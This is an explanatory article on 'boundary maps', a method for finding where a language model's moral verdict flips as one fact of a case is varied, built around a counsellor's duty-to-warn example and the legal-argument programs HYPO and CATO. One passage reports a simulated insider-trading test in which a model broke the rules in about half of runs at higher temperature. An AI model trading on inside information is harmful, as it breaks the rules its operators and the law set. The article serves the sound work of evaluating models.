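# Mapping where an AI system's ethical verdict flips as a case is varied

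## Verdicts, variants and flips

A language model may reverse its answer to a moral question when a single fact in the question changes. A boundary map records where those reversals happen. To make one, a tester changes one fact of a case in ordered steps, gives each version to the model many times, and notes the step at which the model's usual answer changes. The idea comes from research on legal argument, where programs such as HYPO altered the facts of a dispute to test how broadly a ruling applied. With a language model, the aim is to learn which facts its answers depend on.

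### The counsellor's case

A client tells a counsellor in confidence that he means to harm a third person. A user asks a language model whether the counsellor should warn that person. A warning may prevent an injury, but it also breaks a promise, and clients who expect counsellors to break promises may stop confiding in them. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held, over a dissent, that psychotherapists have a duty to protect someone they reasonably believe to be at risk because of what a patient has told them.

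The model's verdict is its answer about what should be done or who is at fault. Here the verdict is either "warn" or "do not warn".

Four aspects of the case vary by degree: how severe the harm is, how likely the client is to carry it out, how firm the promise of confidentiality is, and how close the counsellor is to the target. Each is a dimension, meaning an aspect of a case whose values can be ordered by how strongly they favour one verdict. More severe or more likely harm favours a warning, and a firmer promise favours silence. Closeness is harder to order. Ordinary loyalty gives a counsellor more reason to warn a sister than a stranger, but a professional might see the same closeness as a reason to hand the case to a colleague. The ordering here follows loyalty, so greater closeness favours a warning.

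The client's first name, the weekday he speaks, and the order in which the prompt lists the two possible answers should also make no difference. But this is only a presumption. If the client says he will act on Friday, for example, the day he speaks matters because it determines how much time remains.

A variant is a copy of the case in which the tester changes a chosen feature and holds the rest fixed. Suppose the tester writes the case at five levels of severity and runs each version many times. The verdict rate is the share of runs of the same prompt in which the model gives a particular verdict, so the warn rate is the share that end in "warn". The figures below are illustrative and were not measured on a real model.

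| Severity level | What the client threatens | Illustrative warn rate | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shove that leaves a bruise | 2% | Do not warn |
| 2 | A beating that heals within weeks | 8% | Do not warn |
| 3 | Broken bones and a stay in hospital | 45% | Do not warn |
| 4 | An injury that leaves a permanent disability | 90% | Warn |
| 5 | Death | 98% | Warn |

Counting warnings instead of silences is only a convention. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) use "verdict" and "verdict rate" for AI agents that must either act or hold back. They count whichever action a program can reliably detect, whether or not anyone endorses that action.

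A flip is a change in the majority verdict between a case and its variant, so the verdict rate crosses one half. In the table, the verdict flips between level 3 (broken bones) and level 4 (permanent disability), where the warn rate rises from 45 to 90 percent. The threshold is the point on a dimension at which the verdict flips. With five levels, the tester can only place it between those two injuries. Narrowing it down would take a new variant with an injury worse than broken bones but less severe than permanent disability.

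Flips are a coarse measure, so it is useful to keep the rates alongside them. The illustrative warn rate rises by 43 percentage points between levels 1 and 3 without a flip, while a ten-point rise from 45 to 55 percent would count as one.

So far the tester has one threshold on one dimension. The tester then repeats the five levels while varying whether the threat is idle or comes with a detailed plan, whether there is no promise of confidentiality or a solemn one, and whether the case involves a stranger or a sister. The threshold on severity may shift each time. For instance, a solemn promise might keep the verdict at "do not warn" until the client threatens to kill. The boundary map is the record of where the verdict flips across several dimensions of a case.

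The tester also varies the name, the weekday and the order of the options, none of which should change the threshold. If most verdicts at level 3 favor silence when the client is named Daniel but a warning when the client is named Peter, the flip is arbitrary, because no morally relevant difference between the cases explains it. A flip is principled when such a difference explains it and the verdict changes in a direction that a statable reason supports. Telling the two kinds apart is often harder than in this example and requires separate tests.

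### Why the answer changes from run to run

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. According to the programming site Real Python, the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the model answers the level 3 case with a single token and, at temperature 1, picks "warn" in the illustrative 45 percent of runs. With the same scores, it would pick "warn" in about 40 percent of runs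 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it would never pick "warn", because the software always takes the most likely token.

In that one-token example, temperature can move a rate away from one half but not across it. In longer answers it can move the rate across, because a word drawn by chance early in the text affects everything the model writes after it. Libert and colleagues ran a simulated insider-trading test 300 times at each of a series of temperatures. One model, DeepSeek V3.1, broke the rules in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3 percent at temperature 0.6. That is a flip by the definition above, even though the wording of the case did not change. A boundary map therefore describes a model at particular settings, and its description is incomplete without them.

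Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the randomness from a model's answers. Horace He and colleagues tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). They asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling at the time. When the team switched to software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

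Even if temperature 0 made answers perfectly repeatable, it could still bias the measurement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, relays this warning from the researcher Miller. In Miller's true-or-false example, going from temperature 1 to 0 moved the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate. A tester mapping the counsellor's case at temperature 0 could see only "do not warn" at level 3 and miss that the model was close to an even split.

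With many current models, the tester has no choice anyway. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026. On the larger Claude Opus 5.5, users cannot turn off the reasoning the model may produce before it answers, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, so each run can reach its verdict through different reasoning.

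Running each prompt only once can put the flip in the wrong place. If a tester runs each of the five severity levels once, with the illustrative rates above, the chance of seeing the true pattern, silence up to level 3 and warnings from level 4, is about 44 percent. There is a 36 percent chance that the flip will seem to fall one level too early, between levels 2 and 3. In the remaining fifth of cases, it appears somewhere else or the answers go back and forth. A hundred runs per level are far more reliable, but a true warn rate of 45 percent would still produce a majority for warning about 13 percent of the time. So before interpreting a flip, the tester needs to know the model's noise floor, which is how often its verdict changes when the identical prompt is repeated.

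### Why matching human answers is not enough

The more familiar way to test a model's ethics is to collect cases, ask people for the right answers and count how often the model agrees. Agreement is worth having, but it cannot show what a verdict depends on. This limit is logical, so better data of the same sort will not remove it.

Suppose two imaginary models both output "warn" when the client threatens to kill and "do not warn" when he threatens a shove, matching the human answers perfectly. One responds to the severity of the harm and the other to the word "kill". Ten thousand further cases will leave them tied if that word appears in every grave threat and no minor one. Two well-chosen variants would separate them, one in which the client says he will cut the target's brake lines and another in which he says he will kill the target's tomato plants.

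The case may also be in the model's training data. Much has been written about the duty to warn since the Californian ruling, so a model that answers "warn" when there is a death threat may be repeating the best-known answer. An observer cannot easily tell from the answer alone whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Haas and colleagues, who call this the facsimile problem.

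Libert and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the insider-trading test, which other researchers had already published. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules in 27,000 trials with altered names, wording and formatting. The three models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned in training to recognise this one scenario and refuse. The trials could not show which, because every version kept the structure of the original. Distinguishing the two explanations would have required changing the facts of the case.

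Replacing the single answer with a rate doesn't help much either. In 2023 Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, introduced a forerunner of the verdict rate, a statistical estimate of the probability that a model makes a given choice, and applied it in a survey that included 680 deliberately ambiguous moral scenarios. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a summary of the study, reports that four large commercial models consistently recommended one action over the other, even where common-sense morality offers no obvious answer. This shows how firmly those models answer but not what produces their answers, and a warn rate of 98 percent on a single case has the same limitation.

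Most people would probably agree about levels 1 and 5 of the counsellor's case, but reasonable people will disagree about level 3. A test that marks one side wrong there measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. One way to avoid this is to compare a model's responses with each other. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model picks out the same moral features in two prompts that differ only in ways that should not matter. A boundary map also needs no answer key, unless it is used to judge whether the boundary is in the right place.

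### What existing evaluations measure

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 66 (96 percent) used static cases, which stay the same throughout the evaluation. In 52 papers (75 percent), the researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference answer from crowd workers or experts. Only 28 (41 percent) tested whether judgments were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated queries.

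The first figure counts a dataset as static even if its cases vary. One such dataset holds over 97,000 versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram. A boundary map built from variants written in advance would also count as static. The 41 percent figure is more informative, but it still overstates the relevant work, because consistency tests typically check whether an answer stays the same when it should. Fewer papers examine which facts change the answer. Snoswell and colleagues count 23 (33 percent) that evaluate how models weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and they note that some do so only implicitly, by observing how answers change with the scenario. A boundary map deliberately uses a similar approach.

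Their main complaint applies to boundary maps as well. Almost every test they found gives the model a tidy case in which the important facts already stand out, so in their view nearly all of the model's task is already done. The counsellor's case is tidy in this way. A map drawn from it can show how a verdict changes with the severity of a threat spelled out in the prompt, but not whether the model would have noticed the threat in an hour of rambling conversation.

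Even in the tidy case, the flip between levels 3 and 4 has more than one possible explanation. The model may give serious injuries more weight than promises. The word "permanent", which first appears at level 4, may have changed the verdict by itself. Or level 3 may be so close to an even split that a different phrasing would have moved the threshold down a level. All three would produce the same table, so the table alone can't show why the verdict flipped.

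## How legal argument programs vary a case

Under American trade secret law, a company can sue a competitor that takes confidential information about its product. The outcome often depends on facts that vary by degree, such as how many outsiders already had the information. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley of the University of Massachusetts built HYPO, a program that argued about such disputes. It drew on 33 decided cases, as Bench-Capon reports in *HYPO's Legacy*. A user entered the facts of a new dispute, and HYPO produced arguments for the plaintiff and the defendant, but no verdict. It also suggested changes to the facts that would strengthen one side.

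### The parts of a dimension

Two disputes can look different and still be alike in law. Courts have treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car, because all were dangerous without looking dangerous. Matching the facts directly would miss this similarity, so HYPO compared cases along dimensions.

Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, describes thirteen dimensions, each with the same four parts. The prerequisites are the facts that must hold for a comparison to make sense. The focal slot is the fact that varies, the range is its possible values, and the direction is which side gains as the value rises or falls. The table shows these parts for the dimension about disclosures to outsiders, next to a translation for the counsellor's case.

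| Part | Disclosures to outsiders (HYPO) | Severity of harm (counsellor's case) |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | Two companies compete, and the plaintiff has disclosed some of its product information | A client has threatened a third person |
| Focal slot | The number of outsiders who received the information | The injury the client threatens |
| Range | 0 to 10,000,000 | Five levels, from a bruise to death |
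| Direction | Fewer outsiders favours the plaintiff | A worse injury favours a warning |

A dimension's prerequisites distinguish a value of zero from a missing value. If the record doesn't mention disclosures, HYPO does not treat their number as zero. Ashley calls the dimension a near miss when the only missing prerequisite is the one that would supply the focal slot. Moral prompts have similar gaps. A version of the counsellor's case that doesn't mention a promise of confidentiality differs from one that states there was no promise, and a model may supply the missing fact itself.

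Values that are not numbers are harder to order. HYPO ranked one company's security measures above another's only if the first company had taken all the second's precautions and at least one more. It could not rank a company that only restricted visitors against one that only stamped its documents "confidential". Someone ranking threatened harms of different kinds, such as a broken leg and the loss of a family's savings, would face the same difficulty. Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, counts ten of HYPO's thirteen dimensions as yes-or-no facts rather than scales. That makes them factors in the sense used here, meaning fact patterns that are present or absent and favour one side.

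Rissland and Ashley made a feature a dimension only if at least one court had decided a case because of it or in spite of it. They found these features largely in law review articles and treatises, where footnotes often group cases won by plaintiffs with similar cases won by defendants.

### A three-step argument

In a HYPO argument, one side cites a precedent, the other side responds, and the first side replies. Ashley shows this with *Crown v. Kawneer*, a real case from 1971. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of copying it. But Crown had already sold units to five shops, where people could inspect them, and had disclosed details to another outsider and to Kawneer during contract negotiations. HYPO's record of the case lists seven recipients, none of whom had agreed to keep the information secret. The court ruled for Kawneer. HYPO analysed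 the facts without using that outcome.

HYPO first generates an argument for the defendant, Kawneer. The argument cites *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam*, in which the defendant won against a plaintiff that had disclosed its information to outsiders, and concludes that Kawneer should win too.

The response for Crown distinguishes the precedent, which means pointing to a difference that could justify another result. Midland-Ross had told 97 outsiders, while Crown had told only seven. HYPO then adds a counterexample, *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls*, in which the plaintiff won despite having told 6,000 outsiders, so Crown's seven disclosures need not defeat its claim.

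Kawneer's reply in turn distinguishes *Data General*, where the recipients, unlike Crown's, were obliged to keep the information confidential. Crown had also disclosed its information directly to Kawneer, which had not happened in *Data General*.

HYPO then suggested that Crown's response would be stronger if its disclosures had been restricted. Ashley had the program create a variant of the real case that differed only in placing all seven recipients under confidentiality restrictions. *Data General* shared two dimensions with the variant, the number of disclosures and the restrictions on them, while *Midland-Ross* shared only the number. HYPO treats one precedent as more on point than another if it shares every dimension that the other shares with the current case, and at least one more. *Data General* therefore outranked *Midland-Ross*, and HYPO found no reply for Kawneer.

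Only the defendant had a strong argument on the original facts, but both sides had one in the variant. This is not a flip, because HYPO compares arguments and does not give a verdict. Still, the comparison identifies a fact that Crown's lawyer should check and shows why it matters.

Ashley decided against giving each feature in HYPO a fixed weight and adding up the weights, because a feature that usually matters more than another may matter less when other facts are present or when the amounts differ. This method also fit poorly with how lawyers argue, which is by comparing whole cases. A total would have hidden the conflict between *Midland-Ross* and *Data General* that the argument was about.

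### Inventing hypotheticals

A hypothetical is an imaginary case that tests an argument. In *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device*, Rissland and Ashley give the program HYPO five rules of thumb for making a hypothetical from an existing case. They demonstrate the rules on an invented dispute in which the company Cupcake gained access to Widget-King's confidential information and saved money developing a competing product.

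One of HYPO's rules is to find a near miss, a legal factor that would apply if a missing fact were present, and add that fact. For example, the case description includes no disclosures by Widget-King, so HYPO adds five. The result shows which unrecorded facts could change the argument, and so what a lawyer needs to ask the client.

Another way to vary a case is to make it weaker or stronger along a dimension that already applies. HYPO raises the number of recipients from five to 150, which is more than in *Midland-Ross*. Widget-King can no longer argue that it told fewer people than the plaintiff who lost there, so it must now rely on *Data General*. An arbitrary increase would be easier to make, but HYPO takes such values from real precedents where it can, because their effect on the argument is known in advance and the result is easier to interpret.

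HYPO can also push the value to an extreme, either 6,000, the highest in its collection, or ten million, the permitted maximum. Extreme cases test whether a principle has a limit. For example, a case with ten million signed agreements tests the principle that a company keeps its secret as long as every recipient signs one. HYPO could generate this case, but nothing in the program represented the common-sense point that information known to ten million people is hardly secret, so a person had to notice the absurdity.

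The remaining rules combine features that favour opposite sides. HYPO can add a feature that favours the other side, as when it puts Widget-King's recipients under confidentiality agreements. It can also take a case that one side won and add the feature that decided a different case the other way. For example, IBM won against Telex, which had paid an IBM employee a large bonus to build a competing product and saved time and expense by doing so. The plaintiff in *Automated Systems* lost because its information concerned a customer's business operations. If HYPO changes IBM's information to be of that kind, Telex gains an argument. Often, no court in the collection has decided which of the two competing considerations should prevail.

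An early version of HYPO produced one of these combinations by accident. It started with a very strong case for a plaintiff whose unique technical knowledge about computer hardware had given it a year's lead. HYPO then changed the knowledge to information about bank accounting practices, which should have made the case much weaker under *Automated Systems*. The lawyer using the program immediately saw that the precedent was distinguishable, because the information in that case had not been unique or hard to obtain. This suggested a new argument for protecting business information.

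The same moves would work on the counsellor's case. A tester could add a fact that the prompt leaves out, such as whether the target already knows of the threat. The tester could also gradually widen the threat until it covers a whole school, or set a solemn promise against a detailed plan to kill.

Judges also invent hypotheticals, sometimes varying a case in steps along one dimension. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, the film studio's lawyer argued that Sony was liable if it sold video recorders knowing that people would copy protected programmes. A justice asked whether it would matter if 10 percent of programmes could be copied freely. The lawyer thought that was too little to make a difference. The justice then asked about 50 percent. The lawyer answered that a single protected programme would be enough, and then had to concede that a maker of photocopiers would be liable by the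 same reasoning. The questions showed that the proposed rule had no threshold. The Court ruled for Sony, partly because so many programmes were free to copy.

### Testing a rule in California v. Carney

*California v. Carney* (1985) concerned a motor home parked in a San Diego lot. Drug agents searched it without a warrant and found marijuana. American police generally need a warrant to search a home but not a car, provided they have probable cause, because a car can be driven away before a judge can issue a warrant. A motor home is both a home and a vehicle, so either rule could apply. In 1989, Rissland analysed the justices' questions as movements along dimensions, and the case became a standard example in the field.

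Bench-Capon summarises Ashley's later model of such exchanges, in which a lawyer proposes a test for deciding the case and a judge poses a hypothetical to show that the test covers too much or too little. The lawyer can then keep the test and accept the result, modify the test so that it no longer covers the hypothetical, or abandon it.

California's lawyer in effect proposed a test that would let police search any vehicle without a warrant if it can readily move. A justice asked about a motor home in a trailer park, connected to water and electricity but still on its wheels. In this variant, the vehicle is just as mobile but much more like a house. If police seem to need a warrant there, the test is too broad. The lawyer kept the test, arguing that a vehicle with wheels and an engine could still leave quickly.

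Carney's lawyer argued that the motor home should have a home's protection from searches. A justice asked about a stretch Cadillac parked in a lot with all its curtains drawn, which offered privacy but had little else in common with a house. The lawyer had to either accept that privacy alone was enough, which would let drivers avoid searches by putting up curtains, or name another feature that made the motor home different.

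The Court ruled that the search needed no warrant. Its rule covers a vehicle capable of highway use and "found stationary in a place not regularly used for residential purposes". The motor home in the trailer park falls outside that wording. In a footnote, the Court left open how to treat a motor home that is clearly serving as a residence, and mentioned a connection to utilities among the facts that might matter.

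Bench-Capon draws the law on when a search requires a warrant as a plane with two dimensions, the urgency of the search and the expectation of privacy. An object that cannot move lies at one end of the urgency scale and a car on the highway at the other. Near the extremes, one dimension alone may decide the case. In the middle, the two must be weighed against each other, and a line separates the cases that require a warrant from those that do not. The diagram is close to a boundary map, but its line summarises an interpretation of court rulings rather than a measurement.

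A court's written opinion states the rule but shows little of the hypothetical questions that tested it. Bench-Capon gives this as one reason why researchers lost interest in hypotheticals and turned to modelling how courts justify decisions already made. A language model's explanation of its verdict also justifies a decision in a single case, so it too shows little about how the reasoning would apply if the case were varied.

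### From dimensions to factors

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where his student Vincent Aleven developed CATO, a program for teaching law students to distinguish cases. CATO also dealt with trade secrets, but it replaced HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, each of which always favoured the same side. A person read each case and marked the factors that were present.

This made comparison much simpler, because a student could line up two lists and look for the differences that hurt a particular side. CATO also grouped its factors under more abstract concerns, which helped students judge how much a difference mattered. Suppose a plaintiff won an earlier case with the help of a non-disclosure agreement, and the current plaintiff has none. The current plaintiff can downplay this difference if the defendant knew anyway that the information was confidential, because both facts support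 the same concern. If no other fact supports that concern, the defendant can emphasise the missing agreement. CATO's collection grew to 148 cases.

CATO's factors do not capture degree. The factor for disclosure to outsiders applies whether the plaintiff told seven people or 6,000, so Crown could no longer distinguish *Midland-Ross* by pointing to the number of recipients, and *Data General* would no longer count as the more extreme case. (A separate factor covers disclosure in a public forum.) The person who marks the factors in CATO also decides, before the argument starts, where a fact stops favouring one party and starts favouring the other, which the parties could argue over in HYPO.

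According to Bench-Capon, hypotheticals had no place in CATO because they mainly test the step from facts to factors, and CATO begins after that step. Many later formal models of precedent also begin with factors.

A switching point is the value on a dimension at which a factor starts or stops applying. Bench-Capon takes the term from Adam Rigoni and illustrates it with security measures, ordered here as a single scale. In one imagined precedent, controlling access to the building was not adequate security, and in another, marking the product confidential was, so the switching point lies between those two measures. In a new case, the plaintiff has restricted visitors, which also falls between them. The defendant can argue that even restricting employees, a stronger precaution, would have been inadequate. Anyone who accepts this must accept that restricting visitors was inadequate too. But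 the claim about employees is easier to reject than the claim about visitors, because restricting employees is closer to the measure that was found adequate.

The switching point, where a description such as "adequate security" begins to apply, may differ from the threshold, where the verdict changes. In the counsellor's case, a model might classify a threat as serious from level 2, a beating, yet recommend silence until level 4 because it gives the promise a lot of weight. A boundary map would record the change at level 4 and miss the earlier one. A tester could look for the earlier change by asking separately, at each level, whether the threat is serious. Comparing the two results would help show whether a late threshold reflects a narrow idea of serious harm or a strong commitment to confidentiality.

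### Language models on factors and distinctions

CATO's rules are explicit enough to be used to test language models. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of artificial trade secret cases with four factors each. They presented the cases as lists of factors and used a conventional program to work out the correct answers. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted three tasks with 253 problems each.

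The models did well when they only had to list the distinctions between two cases. In the next task, they used a diagram of CATO's hierarchy to judge whether a given distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed. Accuracy ranged from 64.82 to 92.09 percent across models, where random guessing would give 25 percent. It fell to between 11.46 and 33.99 percent in the last task, which was to find every significant distinction, meaning every one that a lawyer could emphasise and the opponent could not downplay. Models used more reasoning tokens on problems they got wrong than on those they got right.

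The scores are low partly because an answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set, so a model that found two of three significant distinctions scored zero. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, the fall in scores from the first task to the last is relevant to moral cases, because a model may notice every difference between two versions of the counsellor's case and still fail to work out which difference should matter once the others are taken into account.

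Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, rather than their answers. They had a language model write short passages about business disputes and kept 6,992 that expressed a CATO factor and 901 that expressed none. A person checked 220 of the passages and agreed with the labels on 217. The researchers recorded the activations of three small open models as they processed the passages, then trained a simple classifier for each factor to detect from the activations whether the factor was present.

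The classifiers scored at least 0.998 for all 26 factors in all three models, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every passage with the factor ranks above every passage without it. The information was also fairly concentrated. When Zhang and Ashley used another network to break the activations into separate features, a single well-chosen feature averaged about 0.95, while five random features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

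However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well as the one that used the activations. The passages therefore cannot show whether the models represent the legal idea or just the vocabulary that usually expresses it. Even if a model represents a factor, only variants of a case can show whether the model's answers depend on that factor.

### What carries over to ethics

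Much of HYPO's method can be used outside law. A tester can write down the prerequisites, values and direction of a moral dimension before running a model, and use the heuristics for hypotheticals to help choose which variants to write. The tester can also argue from a weaker case to a stronger one. For example, if a threat to break someone's bones justifies a warning, a threat to kill should justify one too, provided nothing else has changed.

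Precedent is harder to apply to language models. The figure of 6,000 disclosures mattered in the argument about Crown because a court had ruled on a case with that number. A court that meets a similar case must follow the earlier ruling or explain why the new case differs. A language model's verdict is not binding, even on the same model's next run. A tester can treat the model's earlier verdicts as precedents and look for contradictions, but this tests only consistency, so a model that always recommended silence would pass, even if it did so when the client threatened to kill.

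Moral relevance is also harder to settle. HYPO's dimensions came from court decisions, and no institution has the same authority over ethics. A person who believes that promises of confidentiality are absolute will deny that the severity of the threat should change the verdict, while someone who cares only about consequences may think it matters most. Lawyers disagree about relevance too. A HYPO dimension needed only one court to have treated the feature as important, and Ashley notes that the same change can strengthen one legal claim while weakening another. But a court ruling can end a legal dispute over relevance, whereas a tester who maps a moral case has to choose the dimensions and defend the choice.

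Ashley and Bruce McLaren applied case comparison to ethics in two programs. Truth-Teller, from the 1990s, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. It listed which reasons for and against telling the truth the two dilemmas shared and which they did not. The dilemmas had no binding rulings, so the program compared reasons and left the decision to the user.

SIROCCO, McLaren's later system, worked with engineering ethics, which has something closer to precedent. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has a code of ethics and a board that publishes opinions on particular cases. Given a new case, SIROCCO retrieved the sections of the code and the past opinions most likely to be relevant, but it did not decide the case either. The board's opinions gave McLaren a record of which principles experienced engineers had applied to which facts, but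 they have no authority outside the profession. A counsellor deciding whether to warn a stranger would need a different code, and a language model that answers questions from everyone has no single profession whose opinions it could follow.

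## Building a boundary map

Mapping the counsellor's case takes seven steps: choose a seed case, choose its dimensions, write the variants, check that nothing else changed, sample verdicts, estimate thresholds, and report the uncertainty. Mistakes in writing the variants are the most serious because more runs won't correct them.

### Seed cases, dimensions and variants

The seed case is the text the tester starts from. Changing its facts should plausibly change the verdict, and it should state a value for every dimension the tester plans to vary, so that the model doesn't have to assume one.

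The fullest published account of these early steps concerns legal advice. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a collection of judged cases that could guide AI systems alongside written principles. They started with 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many from a Reddit legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Its games are free but include small purchases and advertisements, and the company sells its users' data, as its terms of service disclose.

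In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. The experts saw the seed cases next to five generic kinds of AI response: a content warning, a refusal, an answer in broad strokes, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They said which responses they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and which facts that judgement depended on. For the mobile game, they listed where the company operates, whether the advertisers also collect data, whether minors play, what kind of data the company collects, and how the terms of service are worded. Not all of these would count as dimensions in the sense used here, because whether minors play is a yes-or-no fact, and places have no natural order until someone ranks them, say by how strict their privacy laws are.

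A language model, GPT-4, then wrote the variants. Its prompt contained a starting case, one dimension and a number n, which the team called the step size. A larger n is a request for more variants with finer differences between them. The table shows the variants GPT-4 wrote for the mobile game when the dimension was the advertisers' data collection and n was 3.

| Text | What the advertisers do | How the owner describes the company | What the owner asks about |
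|---|---|---|---|
| Seed case | Not stated | Popular, with millions of users | Legal strategy in general |
| Variant 1 | Collect no data | Popular, with a wide user base | Privacy laws, advertising regulations and user consent |
| Variant 2 | Collect data but do not share it with the company | Successful, with millions of users | Data protection regulations, advertising laws and consent requirements |
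| Variant 3 | Collect data and share it with the company | Prominent, with a large footprint | Privacy laws, advertising norms and consent protocols |

The second column lists three values in order of how far the users' data travels, as the team wanted. The seed case can't be placed in that order because it has no information on whether advertisers collect data.

In the last stage, members of the public judge the cases. Each worker reads a case with five responses and rates each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. Workers can also edit a variant, or change its dimension or step size, to remove details that make no sense. Feng and colleagues present this stage as a design, without ratings, and were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough. They show how to produce many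 ordered variants, but they don't show where anyone's judgement flips.

### Dimensions that only the designer sees

A tester who chooses dimensions alone will find flips only on facts the tester already thought important. Workshops are one way to find others. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) describe in more detail what appear to be the same legal workshops, although they count seven rather than six. They drew 25 dimensions from the discussions and sorted them into four groups: the user, the question, the AI system's abilities and the effects on society. One dimension was whether the user could realistically get the help that an answer recommends. The experts also raised the unlicensed practice of law, confidentiality and liability for bad advice, which Cheong and colleagues say earlier research on language models had overlooked.

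For the counsellor's case, the tester could consult counsellors, former clients and people who have received such a warning. A counsellor might ask whether a warning could go out without naming the client. Someone who had been warned might ask whether the target has anywhere safe to go. The dimensions chosen so far cover neither question.

Experts share blind spots too. Eighteen of the 20 in the legal workshops worked in the United States, and Feng and colleagues call for people who know non-Western legal systems. Having two groups list dimensions independently would give some idea of what one group misses. The tester can also ask each group to rank the levels. If the groups disagree, as they might about the counsellor's closeness to the target, the tester should note on the map whose ranking it uses.

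Several later tools involve more people. *PolicyCraft* (2024) lets members of a community write and revise their rules while they debate concrete cases. *Policy Maps* (2024) is a visual map meant to help the people who write a model's rules find situations the rules do not cover, and the researchers tried it with 12 practitioners. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) watched nine mental health experts draft rules for a chatbot over 19 workshops, then built *PolicyPad*, an editor in which a group can write a rule and immediately test a model that follows it. In a trial, 22 experts in mental health and law wrote more novel rules with *PolicyPad* than with a simpler tool, including rules on when a model should defer to a human expert.

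Of these, the program in *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a boundary map. It is for designing chatbots for online communities, and it generates cases that probe the limits of what the designers intended. In an online experiment, participants found these cases better than ordinary test cases at exposing disagreement about how the chatbot should behave.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares such work to the way courts develop a rule, where each new set of facts exposes an ambiguity that someone then has to settle. Caputo has since begun working with some of the Case Repositories researchers, so the endorsement is not independent. The comparison is also about how cases help people write rules. None of these tools measures the point at which a model's verdict changes.

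### Variants that change too much

The last two columns of the mobile game table should have stayed constant. In the seed case, the owner asks an open question about strategy, while all three variants ask about privacy, advertising and consent, each in different words. If a model answered variant 3 more cautiously than variant 2, the cause could be the shared data or the new phrasing.

Moral dilemmas have the same problem. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) had GPT-4o add context to dilemmas from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. They told it to keep the possible actions, the number of people and the main outcomes fixed, then reviewed its work by hand. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variant meant to spell out the consequences says the killing could also prevent further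 crimes, which is a new reason to do it. The variant meant to add only emotion also adds a new fact, a recording of screams. The variants are longer too, averaging 46 words with consequences and 49 with emotion, compared with 36 for the base cases.

Automatic checks catch only some of this. Sauter and Schirmer also edited some base cases to make them neutral, then used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning to confirm that each still matched its original. The edited cases scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. A low score would show that one story had turned into another, but adding a single clause may hardly change the score.

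A template prevents most accidental changes. The tester writes the counsellor's case once, leaves a gap where the client states the threat, and fills it with five phrases of similar length. If the template reads badly, a second person can read each variant without knowing which dimension the tester meant to change, and write down the value of every dimension. The tester keeps the variant only if the intended dimension is the only one that changed. The tester can also add a few neutral words to the seed case to measure the effect of length alone, and write two or three complete sets of variants in different wording to check whether the threshold stays in place.

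Editing cannot fully separate the factors in a case, because changing one can affect what the model infers about another. A threat to kill may sound less sincere than a threat to shove someone, since people say such things in anger. Raising the severity of the threat could then lead the model to infer that the client is less likely to act, even though the prompt never mentions likelihood. The tester can limit this by stating that likelihood at every level of severity.

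### Sampling and summarising verdicts

Each run of a variant needs a fresh session so that earlier answers can't influence it. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers per text, ten for each combination of three question wordings and two option orders. A program sorted the answers into the two actions, refusals and invalid replies, and a language model classified those the program could not sort. When a model gave no usable answer to one of the wordings, they entered a rate of one half for that wording. This simplifies the arithmetic but makes a model that always refuses look evenly split, so a boundary map should list refusals separately.

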